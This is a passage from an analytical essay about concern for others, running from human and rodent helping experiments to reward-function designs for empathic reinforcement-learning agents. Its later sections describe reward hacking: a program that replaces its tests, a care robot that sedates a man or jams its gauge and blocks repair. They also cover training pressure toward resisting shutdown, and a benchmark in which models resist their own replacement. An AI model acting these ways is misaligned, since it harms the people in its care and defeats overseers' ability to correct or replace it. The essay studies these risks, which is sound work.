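People also put less effort into earning money for others than for themselves. In a typical experiment, a participant can rest, or squeeze a handgrip to earn a larger reward for themselves or for a stranger. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies. People are less likely to choose to squeeze for a stranger, and they squeeze less hard when they do. Experiments with mental effort have similar results. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026) reports that the difference continues after the work is done, when effort increases the value of people's own rewards but reduces the value of rewards for others.

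Massaccesi and colleagues then replaced the money with painful electric shocks. In each trial, their 50 participants could rest, and someone would get six shocks, or squeeze the handgrip to cut the number to between one and five. The shocks were for the participant in half the trials and for a stranger in the other half. The squeeze took 40% to 80% of the participant's full strength. The researchers told participants that they would pick a few trials at random at the end and deliver the shocks. In fact, they always picked trials that left one, two and five shocks, and the "stranger" worked for them and received no shocks.

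This time the gap disappeared. Participants chose to work in 67% of trials for themselves and 71% for the stranger, a difference that could easily be chance, and they squeezed equally hard for both. A simple formula described their choices well:

value of working = −(shocks remaining) − κ × (effort level)²

Effort levels run from 1 to 5, and κ measures how much a person minds effort. It averaged 0.19 when participants worked for themselves and 0.17 when they worked for the stranger. Suppose you can either rest and get six shocks or squeeze at level 4 and get two. Resting is worth −6 and squeezing is worth −2 − 0.19 × 4², or about −5.0, so you would squeeze. If you had to squeeze at level 5, it would be worth about −6.8, so you would rest. With κ at 0.17, the two values for squeezing are about −4.7 and −6.3, so you would make the same choices for the stranger.

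### Sparing others pain

Lengersdorff and colleagues had already found a case in which people did better for someone else. They gave 96 men a version of the symbol task in which one symbol led to a painful shock 30% of the time and the other 70%. The shocks went to the participant in some blocks and to another man in the rest. The researchers worked out which choice an ideal learner would make on each trial, given what the participant had seen so far. Participants matched the ideal learner slightly more often when the other man would get the shock. Based on the fitted figures, a typical participant matched it on about 81% of choices for the other man and 78% for himself.

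Learning rates were the same for both. What differed was how consistently participants acted on what they had learned. In the model, the chance of choosing symbol A over symbol B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where β is the participant's sensitivity to value. With β at 0, choices are random, and with a very large β the participant always takes the symbol that seems better. It averaged 4.7 when participants chose for themselves and 5.5 when they chose for the other man. If A seems better by 0.2, the first figure gives a 72% chance of choosing it and the second gives 75%. Participants may have been more careful with somebody else's pain, or less willing to experiment at his expense.

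In the best-known study of this kind, *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014), participants chose between options that each combined an amount of money for themselves with a number of shocks, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Most gave up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one, which psychologists call *hyperaltruism*.

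The usual model of such choices compares a more painful option with a less painful one:

value of the more painful option = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Here κ stands for aversion to harm rather than to effort. Someone with a κ of 0.5 for shocks to themselves will accept an extra shock for anything over 1 unit of money. If their κ is 0.6 when the stranger gets the shock, they will accept one only for more than 1.5 units.

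Any differences between the people who volunteered for the money and pain experiments can't be the whole explanation, because *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found both tendencies in the same participants. They put less effort into earning money for others than for themselves, but were more averse to harming others than themselves. They chose the less painful option in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and in 37% when the shocks were for themselves. The shocks were imaginary, though, so participants gave up nothing by being kind.

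### Why money and pain may differ

People may care more about preventing losses than about providing gains, but that isn't a sufficient explanation. *Prosocial Gains and Losses* (2021) reviews several bargaining experiments in which people treated each other more fairly when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain. In the effort experiments, however, people also worked less to save a stranger from losing money than to avoid losing it themselves.

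Another possible explanation is that the stakes were unequal. Many participants are students who came for the pay. If they want the money badly but don't much mind a brief shock, they would look selfish about money and generous about pain even if they cared about the stranger equally in both cases. Researchers can't rule this out without matching the money and the shocks by how much they matter to each participant.

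People may also be cautious because they don't know how badly a shock hurts somebody else. Massaccesi and colleagues' participants rated the stranger's shocks as less unpleasant than their own, so they didn't assume that shocks hurt the stranger more.

The best-supported explanation is that people follow a rule against profiting from someone else's pain. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) first repeated the choice between money and shocks with 80 participants. When the more painful option earned participants extra money, they were more reluctant to choose it if a stranger would receive the shocks than if they would themselves, as in Crockett and colleagues' experiment. When it saved them from losing money, this extra reluctance disappeared. The shocks hurt the stranger equally in both cases, so concern for the stranger's pain can't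 explain the change on its own. In a second study, a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin restored the extra reluctance, and participants who received it were more likely to see the task as harming others.

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, also tested whether people would accept pain for a stranger's gain. Their 63 participants accepted or rejected offers of money that came with a shock. They accepted fewer offers when they would get the money and a stranger would get the shock than when they would get both, which again matches Crockett and colleagues' result. But they accepted the fewest when they would get the shock and the stranger would get the money. Those who were most reluctant to profit from the stranger's pain were no more willing than others to suffer for the stranger's gain.

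Reluctance to harm people and willingness to look after them are therefore partly separate, and only the second comes close to concern for others. If an engineer gave the care robot a strong aversion to hurting the old man, it might still do nothing when he forgot to eat.

### Whether reputation explains it

In Lengersdorff and colleagues' experiment, the other man sat beside the scanner and participants believed that he would see the results of their choices, so they may have been protecting their reputations as well as him. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that participants who said they easily catch other people's emotions showed a larger advantage for the other man. Those who said they get upset by other people's problems showed a smaller one, however, so the link with empathy isn't simple.

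Kim and colleagues tested the effect of an audience. After a first block of the symbol task, they told about half the participants that someone would watch the second block through screen sharing. Among participants who had first learned faster for themselves, being watched raised the learning rate for the other person and lowered it for themselves. Similar participants without an audience changed less. Those who had first learned at least as fast for the other person showed no reliable change. So an audience can produce some of what looks like concern for others, mainly in people who otherwise show less of it.

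But reputation can't easily explain everything. Crockett and colleagues' stranger was anonymous, and Massaccesi and colleagues' participants never met the person they were sparing, although they knew each other's names. Those participants worked as hard for that person as for themselves, but no harder. Having an audience may explain why Lengersdorff and colleagues' participants did better for the other man than for themselves. In private, they might have done about equally well for both. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks. The experimenters could also see every choice, and some participants may have wanted to impress them.

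### Rats that open doors

Rats presumably don't worry about what an experimenter thinks of them. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube and put its cagemate in the arena outside. Only the free rat could open the tube's door. Without training, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it over 12 daily sessions, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube or one holding a toy rat. When the researchers added a second tube full of chocolate chips, rats opened both about equally fast and often left some chocolate for the companion.

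The free rat's wish for company probably explains some of the door-opening, but not all of it. Ben-Ami Bartal's team had tried to rule out this motive by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening it. But these rats had already learned to open the door when it did bring company. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues started rats on the separate compartment, and these rats didn't get quicker at opening the door until it led to contact. In 2020 Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel used a more unpleasant trap, a pool of water, and their rats learned to release a soaked companion even when they couldn't join it afterward.

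A rat might also open the door to relieve its own distress. In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats mostly stopped freeing their companions but still opened tubes to get chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too sleepy or clumsy. Distress therefore seems to be part of the motive. This doesn't make the motive selfish, since affective empathy means being distressed by another's distress. Researchers could test whether the rat wants its companion free or only wants to feel better by giving it an easy way to leave and seeing whether it stays to help.

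### Rats that give up food

Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) tested whether rats would accept less food or more effort to avoid harming another rat. Each rat could get food from either of two levers. Once it had a favorite, the researchers made that lever also shock a rat next door. Many rats, though not all, switched to the other lever, even when it was harder to press or gave one pellet instead of two. They did not switch when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the other gave one. Rats also stopped avoiding the harmful lever when the researchers temporarily shut down the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to a rat's own pain.

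This resembles the choices that Crockett and colleagues gave people, but nobody offered the rats the same food for shocks to their own feet. If a rat gives up one pellet to spare its neighbor a shock and refuses to give up two, we learn roughly how much food it will forgo for its neighbor, but not whether it would forgo more for itself. The squeals of a shocked rat may also be unpleasant to hear, so the rat may have avoided the lever as it would avoid one that set off an alarm.

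### Mice that tend the unconscious

In 2025 several teams reported that mice tend unconscious companions. In one study, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues placed a mouse with an anesthetized partner. The mouse first sniffed and groomed its partner, then licked and bit its mouth and often pulled its tongue forward. Pulling the tongue widened the partner's airway, and partners treated this way woke sooner. When the researchers put a small object in the partner's mouth, the mouse usually removed it. Mice tended partners they knew more than strangers, and stopped once the partner was awake.

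No one had trained or rewarded the mice, and because an unconscious partner can't squeal, one of the objections to the lever experiment doesn't apply. A wish for company is harder to rule out. A mouse that gets no response from a familiar partner may try rougher and rougher ways of getting one until it succeeds. It would then revive its partner without knowing that the partner was in danger.

None of these rodent experiments measured how fast an animal learns to rescue itself under matching conditions, so they can't show whether animals learn this faster than they learn to rescue others. They do show that helping can appear without training in species whose social drives are much simpler than ours.

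Experience still affects whom a rat helps. In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats freed strangers of a strain they had lived with for a few weeks, but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth among another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. The rats had inherited the drive to help, though, and a newly built robot has no such drive unless its designers find a way to supply one.

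## Writing other people's welfare into a reward function

Designers can try to give a machine a drive to help others by making their welfare part of its reward. Researchers have done this in several ways in small simulated worlds, and the agents often become helpful, but they have few ways to cheat in these worlds.

### Agents that share food

Yoshida and Man modeled their food-sharing world on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. The agent that can reach the food, called the possessor, chooses whether to eat it or pass it on. At each step, a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and it then stays hungry until it gets food. A run lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent goes hungry for ten steps in a row.

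The researchers trained possessors under four conditions:

| Condition | Sees partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the reward | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food when the partner needed it |

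A selfish possessor has no reason to feed its partner, even though the partner's starvation ends the run. A homeostatic reward function rewards an agent only when its own drive falls. A possessor that always eats can get no more reward, so it loses nothing when the run stops.

### When sharing pays

Coupling doesn't make an agent share in every situation. In this world, hunger raises an agent's drive by 2.94. Suppose the possessor is fed, its partner is hungry, and the possessor looks one step ahead:

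1. If it eats, it is certain to stay fed.
2. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which raises its own expected drive by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29.
3. Passing lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, which counts for w × 2.94 in the possessor's reward.
4. So passing is better if w × 2.94 is more than 0.29, which means that w must exceed 0.1.

If both are hungry, the possessor has to give up 2.94 of relief to give its partner the same amount, so it should do so only if the weight w exceeds 1. The researchers set w to 0.5, so the possessor should feed itself first and then its partner. Helping is worthwhile when the weight times the partner's gain exceeds the possessor's loss, just as Hamilton's rule weights the gain by relatedness.

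The same arithmetic explains why possessors that couldn't see their partners gave away so much food. With w at 0.5, a fed possessor should pass food whenever the chance that its partner is hungry is above about 11%. That chance is already 19% two steps after the partner's last meal.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the experiment with a much simpler agent that plans by fixed rules instead of learning. Again, letting the agent see its partner's energy changed nothing. With coupling, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it at a coupling weight of about 0.91. This is far above 0.1 because the food was worth as much to the agent as to its partner. Eating left the agent with 0.79 units of energy and the partner with 0.19, while passing left them with 0.54 and 0.44.

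Sanyal also built a corridor in which the agent had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the other. A weight of 0.25 was enough to make the agent help there. When living and moving used more energy, however, the agent didn't help at any weight up to 1. It also stopped helping when Sanyal replaced the partner's energy reading with a wrong one.

Sanyal emphasizes that the planner scores only the agent's own predicted state, with no separate bonus for the partner's welfare. This helps explain the mechanism, but it matters less for judging how easy concern for others is to instill, because someone still had to connect the partner's energy to the agent's score.

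### Carrying food and reading expressions

Yoshida and Man had already tested learning agents in a similar corridor. In one version, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from the partner's expression, using what it had learned from its own. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, so a partner that started at its set point and received no food would die after about 333 steps. Possessors that only observed their partner kept the pair going for about 300 to 370 steps, so they were more or less letting the partner starve. Coupled possessors averaged about 2,100 steps, and those that could also observe the partner averaged 2,600 to 2,800.

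Even when Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained, so that it turned expressions into arbitrary numbers, coupled possessors still kept the pair alive for 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average. Some of the help in the corridor evidently didn't depend on reading the partner correctly. They didn't see this result in the simpler food-sharing world and don't have a full explanation for it.

In their last world, both agents moved freely around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other, while uncoupled agents didn't, even when they could see that their partner was in trouble.

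The selfish agents had little reason to help, even though each might one day need rescuing. An agent had only a 0.05% chance of an accident at each step. If these agents discounted the future as steeply as those in the food-sharing world, a rescue hundreds of steps away was worth almost nothing to them. Accidents also happened only while both agents could move, so an agent was safe while its partner was stranded. The selfish agents' failure to help is therefore weak evidence about how easily concern for others could arise.

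### Putting oneself in the cat's place

Yoshida and Man's agents needed either a direct reading of their partner's energy or a partner that expressed it just as they did. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had tried to do without either. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow from each action. In their version, the program also constructs the situation in which the robot and the other agent have swapped places, and uses the robot's own estimates to judge it:

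value = selfishness × value of own place + (1 − selfishness) × value of the other's place

Suppose a robot can go straight ahead and hit a cat, or go around it. Going straight is worth 10 to the robot, but being in the cat's place would be worth only 2. If the robot goes around, its own place is worth 8 and the cat's is worth 9. A robot with a selfishness of 1 counts only its own place, so it goes straight, because 10 is more than 8. With a selfishness of 0.5, it averages the two places and goes around, because 8.5 is more than 6.

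This version extends value from oneself to others, much as spillover is supposed to, but learning can't gradually remove it because the program adds the other's imagined value at every step.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in a room where a robot and a wandering cat could harm each other by colliding. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, learned faster and survived longer. Less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

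This is one of the few cases in which researchers trained the same learner with more and less concern for another, and the selfish version learned faster. But the cat was the only source of danger, and it left the room when harmed. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can survive more easily if it is allowed to get rid of the cat. It doesn't show whether concern for cats is harder to learn.

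The design does give self-protection priority in another way, since the robot knows that collisions are bad for the cat only because they have been bad for the robot. If the cat had been harmless, the robot would have had no experience of harm to draw on when imagining itself in the cat's place.

In a second test, a robot shared a room with a simulated person and nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1 to them, the second 0.9, and so on, so a robot that already had four would gain 0.6 from another, while a person with none would gain 1. Robots with a selfishness of 0.5 divided the batteries most equally, and those with a selfishness of 0.25 left themselves with less than the person.

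The method follows the golden rule, treating others as you want to be treated, so it fails when others want something different. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from being plugged into a wall but a cat won't. They suggest that a "platinum rule", treating others as they want to be treated, would require learning what others value. Their robot also had to know what surrounded the cat even when the cat was out of sight.

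*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the assumption that both agents want the same things. Its example is someone who loves chocolate, dislikes liquorice and sees another person enjoying liquorice. The observer can understand the pleasure by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. The program does this with a second network, which finds the smallest change to the other agent's situation that would make the learner act as the other did. The learner then applies its own value function to the changed situation to estimate what the original is worth to the other agent.

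In some of their games, the other agent was locked behind a door that only the learner could open, and in others that agent could harm the learner. The method produced more consistent estimates of what the other agent wanted than the alternatives they tested. But it assumes that everything one agent values has a counterpart that the other values about as much, and a robot that has wanted only charge and working motors may have no counterpart for an old man's grief.

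### Guilt, envy and fair shares

Other researchers built concern for others into the way an agent compares its rewards with everyone else's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

utility = own reward − α × (average shortfall behind others) − β × (average lead over others)

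The α term, a crude model of envy, counts only the gaps to agents that have more, and the β term, a crude model of guilt, counts only the gaps to agents that have less. Each term averages over all the other agents, with the remaining gaps counted as zero. Suppose one of five agents has ten apples and the others have two each. With the values that worked best in the study, α = 5 and β = 0.05, the rich agent loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 if it has the guilt term. A poor agent with the envy term loses 5 × 8/4 = 10. The agents incurred these penalties at every step, based on a running total of recent rewards, so even the small guilt term added up.

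Hughes and colleagues tested the formula in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean up waste. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the players leave enough nearby apples unpicked. In both, a player can give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning. Delaying the guilt removed the benefit. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so the method needed almost everyone in the group to be one. Envy worked best in Harvest, where one envious agent could keep the others from overharvesting by fining them, though the fines used up a very large share of what the group gained.

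An envious agent can improve a group's results without caring how anyone else fares. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that took away a richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. Guilty agents sometimes gave away their own apples. But the formula doesn't penalize misery that everybody shares, and it requires everyone's welfare to be measured in the same unit. An engineer could use it for agents that all want apples, but she would struggle to compare her robot's charge with the old man's wellbeing.

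Two years later, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a *social value orientation*, a target for how rewards should be divided. They expressed it as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An angle of 0° means the agent gets everything, 45° means it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° means the others get everything. If an agent has three apples and the others average one, its angle is about 18°. If its target is 45°, it receives a penalty proportional to the 27° gap.

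In their version of Cleanup, groups of selfish agents earned a total reward of about −10 because of fines. Groups with a target of 45° earned 1, and groups of complete altruists earned 564. The 45° agents may have done poorly because the formula is satisfied equally well whether everyone has one apple or a hundred.

The altruists' apples ended up with a few individuals. On an equality scale where 1 means that everyone gets the same, complete altruists scored 0.41 in Cleanup and 0.29 in a game like Harvest, where selfish agents scored 0.90. Some agents have to eat the apples even when every agent wants the others to have them, and a few of the altruists came to specialize in taking them. Mixed groups with an average target of 75° did better in Cleanup, with a total of 1,939 and an equality score of 0.87.

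*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) continued this work, linking the variety of behavior in mixed groups to training agents that can cooperate with partners they have never met. The altruists also show engineers the risk of setting the weight on a robot's own welfare to zero, since a care robot that never charges itself will soon be unable to care for anyone.

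### Keeping someone else's options open

All these designs need some measure or estimate of what the other agent gets or wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for a design that doesn't. They started from instrumental convergence, the same argument used to predict self-protection. If staying alive, gaining resources and keeping options open help with most goals, a helper can protect another agent and give it resources and options without knowing its goal.

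In the simplest version, the helper's reward is the number of places the other agent, the leader, can reach within a set number of steps. In another, it is the entropy of the leader's future position, which measures how unpredictable that position is. The researchers trained the leader first, then held its behavior fixed while the helper learned.

In one test, a door separated the leader from an apple, and only the helper could open it, by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to do this. In a foraging game that needed two agents to pick an apple, the helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and did better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because sharing the reward gave a helper feedback only when a pursuer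 caught the leader, while the number of escape routes changed all the time.

The method failed when the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers with a short planning horizon blocked the entrance because the leader would have had fewer places to go inside. A care robot might similarly keep the old man out of his bathroom because he can reach more places from the hallway.

Entropy causes another problem because it depends on what the leader is likely to do, which may be much less than it could do. Suppose the man's home has four rooms and he spends 90% of his time in his armchair, dividing the rest equally among the other three rooms. The entropy of his position is about 0.6 bits. If he wandered among all four rooms at random, it would be 2 bits, so a robot could more than triple its reward by getting him to wander.

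*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced such counts with a learned estimate of *empowerment*, or how much a person's actions influence what happens later. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to a language model that suggests code. They trained the model to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

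They found these points by having another language model estimate how likely each continuation was. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.65, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.19. With a threshold of 0.25, the assistant learns to stop after the third.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, though it made 38% fewer of them. The method taught one helpful habit using only code that people had already written, with no need to collect ratings from users. But learning when to stop writing code is very different from learning to care about the programmer's welfare.

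### Helping one person at another's expense

Giving one person more options can leave others with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one. They tested for this effect in simulated grids where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions.

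The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the grids stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. So the problem depends partly on whose welfare the designer includes. Setting the coupling weight involves the same choice, because a designer who gives a robot a weight for its owner still has to choose weights for the neighbors.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that combines the power of everyone affected, meaning their ability to pursue a wide range of goals. It gives more weight to gains for people with little power, and it accounts for social norms and human mistakes. The system maximizes the total only "softly", so it favors better plans without always choosing the best one. They cautiously suggest that this approach may be safer than having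 a machine maximize people's welfare directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove which mathematical forms of the objective follow from the properties they want. They also work out its likely consequences in a few simple situations, but these can't show how it would work in a powerful system.

### What a strong optimizer does with a kind reward

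These agents were weak, and their worlds gave them few actions. Yoshida and Man's possessor could eat the food or pass it, but it could not tamper with the reading of its partner's energy. It could raise the score only by feeding the partner, so any increase in the score also improved the partner's welfare.

Suppose a care robot's reward depends on how likely an old man is to be happy, as judged from its camera. Keeping him company gives a 70% chance of a good reading, and secretly sedating him gives 99%. A robot that never thinks of sedation will keep him company and appear to care about him, but a more capable robot with the same reward function will think of sedation and choose it.

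Byrnes calls the algorithms that cause this "ruthless-ifiers" in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. In his example, the innocent idea that it is good if the human is happy becomes the aim of maximizing the probability that the human is happy, which suggests drugging people by force. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that can run a company for years or invent a new science doesn't do so by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones.
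2. In practice there are two explanations. It may search for whatever actions bring about the outcomes it wants, or it may imitate people.
3. An AI that imitates people will usually share their restraint.
4. An AI that searches will use any means that works, unless its designers find a way to prevent this.
5. Imitation alone can't take an AI far beyond what people have already done, so a superintelligence will have to search.

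The fourth step has the most support. Researchers know that programs trained by trial and error exploit whatever their designers forgot to rule out. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests. The program can score well by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

The second and fifth steps are easier to dispute. One commenter expects that developers could keep training an AI's character while it learns, so that it searches for good plans but rejects cruel ones, and adds that people interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold. Byrnes replies that an AI that keeps learning without human help needs some objective standard of success to stay on track, and that pursuing this standard would gradually weaken the niceness it had learned from people. Another commenter notes that trial and error already makes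 up a growing share of language model training, which blurs the distinction between imitation and search.

Byrnes's conclusion depends on how much of the final training signal will reflect people's real interests, which nobody knows yet. But his argument applies even when the designer is careful and the reward is unselfish, because a sincere attempt to write concern for others into the reward function is enough to produce the sedative.

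### Rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes thinks human kindness survives clever planning because part of our reward depends on what we think. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and says nearly all rewards in AI research are behaviorist. One exception is a reward for curiosity, which depends on whether something is new to the learner.

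He illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being who offers him a series of deals. In one, he can press a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, and his wife gets a small bubble tea. Nobody will ever find out. He wouldn't press it, because just thinking about the aliens would feel bad, like stubbing a toe. A learner with a behaviorist reward that can't detect the aliens would get the tea without any penalty. After enough deals like this, it would learn that harming others is fine if nobody sees.

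The same distinction applies to the sedative. A reward function based on camera images would reward the robot because the old man looks calm. One with access to the robot's plan might penalize the thought of drugging him before the robot acted on it. But this would require a reliable way to detect that thought inside a neural network, and the robot would have a reason to plan in ways that the reward function couldn't detect.

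Yoshida and Man's reward is behaviorist, since it depends on the partner's energy, or on an estimate of it from the partner's expression. Empathic Deep Q-learning comes a little closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because it uses the learner's own judgment of an imagined situation. But the program constructs that situation at fixed moments, from facts the simulation supplies. It wouldn't penalize a robot for planning to harm a cat the robot hadn't yet met.

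### Who pays for a gamed reward

Self-regarding rewards can be gamed too. If the battery robot jams its gauge at the set point, its drive falls to zero, just as if it had charged the battery. The gauge is part of the robot's own body, so jamming it may be easier than drugging someone. Addictive drugs similarly give people reward without what the reward evolved to track.

None of these simulations let an agent fake either kind of signal, so they can't show which kind agents would fake more. Yoshida and Man's world would be a good place to test this. Researchers could add one button that makes the possessor's own energy read high and another that does the same for its partner's, then count how often agents press each at different values of w.

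Even if agents gamed self-regarding and other-regarding rewards equally, errors in the self-regarding ones would tend to be easier to notice, because they harm the agent itself. A robot that jams its battery gauge runs flat and stops, so the engineer finds the fault and seals the gauge on the next model. Natural selection applies a similar correction, because an animal that feels full without eating starves. When a care robot sedates an old man to raise its score, he is harmed but the robot keeps working. Its score is excellent, so the engineer may not notice the error for months, until someone checks on the man.

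This gives the specification reading of the claim some support, even if self-regarding rewards have no fewer loopholes. The support is strongest for simple machines. A more capable robot that earned reward for every minute its gauge read full might jam the gauge and stop the engineer from repairing it while still keeping the battery charged, so the harm from its cheating would fall on her.

A self-regarding reward can also harm people without being gamed. Suppose the engineer seals the gauge and writes the battery reward perfectly, but a storm then cuts power to every outlet except the one running the old man's oxygen machine. The robot will unplug the machine to charge itself.

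## What language models protect without being trained to

Yoshida and Man's agents started without any habits, so their reward function determined what they came to protect. A language model may already have picked up habits of both self-protection and care from human writing before any reward training.

### What a model could inherit

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* that human text is full of reasoning about survival, and that a model absorbs it by learning to predict the text. Even when people write about money, work or conflict rather than survival, they rely on rules of thumb that helped their ancestors stay alive. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Survive at All Costs*, using Maslow's hierarchy of needs. In Maslow's theory, people who can't meet their basic needs have little motivation left for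 ethics or the law. By analogy, a model that learned from human writing might also behave badly under threat.

The same argument applies to care. To continue a story about a mother with a sick child, a model has to predict that she will stay up all night with him. That is no harder to learn than predicting that a hiker will back away from a bear.

A language model also lacks the battery robot's advantage of having a gauge for its own survival. News of a planned shutdown usually reaches it in a message, just as news of a user's illness does. Writers often name the feelings they describe, so the text supplies many of the labels that the engineer needed for her care robot. The argument from direct access to one's own state therefore gives little reason to expect these models to protect themselves first.

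Imitation teaches a model many characters, though. A story about a computer that discovers a plan to unplug it usually continues differently from a story about a nurse on a night shift, and the model learns to continue both. If models get their drives this way, small changes in wording should strongly affect which drive appears.

### What trial and error could change

Developers increasingly follow this imitation with reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software. Lu and colleagues point out that the reward usually depends on how much of the task the model completes, so a model may learn to resist shutdown to get more reward.

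Suppose a model in training succeeds at 60% of its uninterrupted runs, but 5% of its runs are stopped early and score zero. A model that accepts interruptions succeeds 57% of the time, and one that finds a way around them succeeds 60%. Training would slowly favor avoiding interruptions, although nobody intended it. It wouldn't favor concern for a bystander whose welfare has no effect on the score.

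Developers could remove this pressure by leaving interrupted runs out of the training data, or reverse it by rewarding the model for stopping when told. They also use reinforcement learning to make models considerate, because people who rate answers tend to prefer considerate ones. Reinforcement learning therefore shifts the balance toward self-protection only if developers mostly reward the model for finishing tasks and pay little attention to how it does so.

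### One upgrade, two roles

Developers train models to deny wanting to survive, so asking them about it reveals little. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's advice changes with its role. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model advised the company twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it.

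Suppose the current system scores 80% and its proposed replacement 82%. A model can reasonably think the two-point gain does or doesn't justify the trouble of switching, but its answer shouldn't depend on which system it is. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it is that system, and switching when it is the replacement.

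Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 3.5%, while GPT-5.2 Chat had 61.3% and a version of Grok 4 Fast had 77.7%. Models with high rates tended to invent risks and costs of switching when they were the system in use, and to dismiss them when they were the candidate. A model that flipped a coin each time would have a rate of 25%, so rates in the twenties would mean little on their own. But a coin would produce the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that reversal extremely rare.

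A model that recommends itself as the candidate may only be acting like a job applicant, which isn't self-protection. To check this, the researchers also asked each model to judge the scenarios as an outsider. In the models with the highest rates, the advice given as the candidate mostly matched the advice given as an outsider, while the advice given as the existing system didn't, so most of the inconsistency came from resisting replacement. But when the two systems scored almost the same, at least one model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly favored the existing system when judging as an outsider, so in those cases it was exaggerating as the candidate.

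The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal, as the inheritance argument predicts. Migliarini and colleagues tried several additions on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that answers at once and one that reasons first:

| Added to the prompt | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
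| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The version that reasons first had more reinforcement learning, yet its rate was less than half as high. This counts against a simple prediction that more reinforcement learning means more self-protection. However, that version's rate also fell when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, so its low rate may partly result from inferring what the testers wanted.

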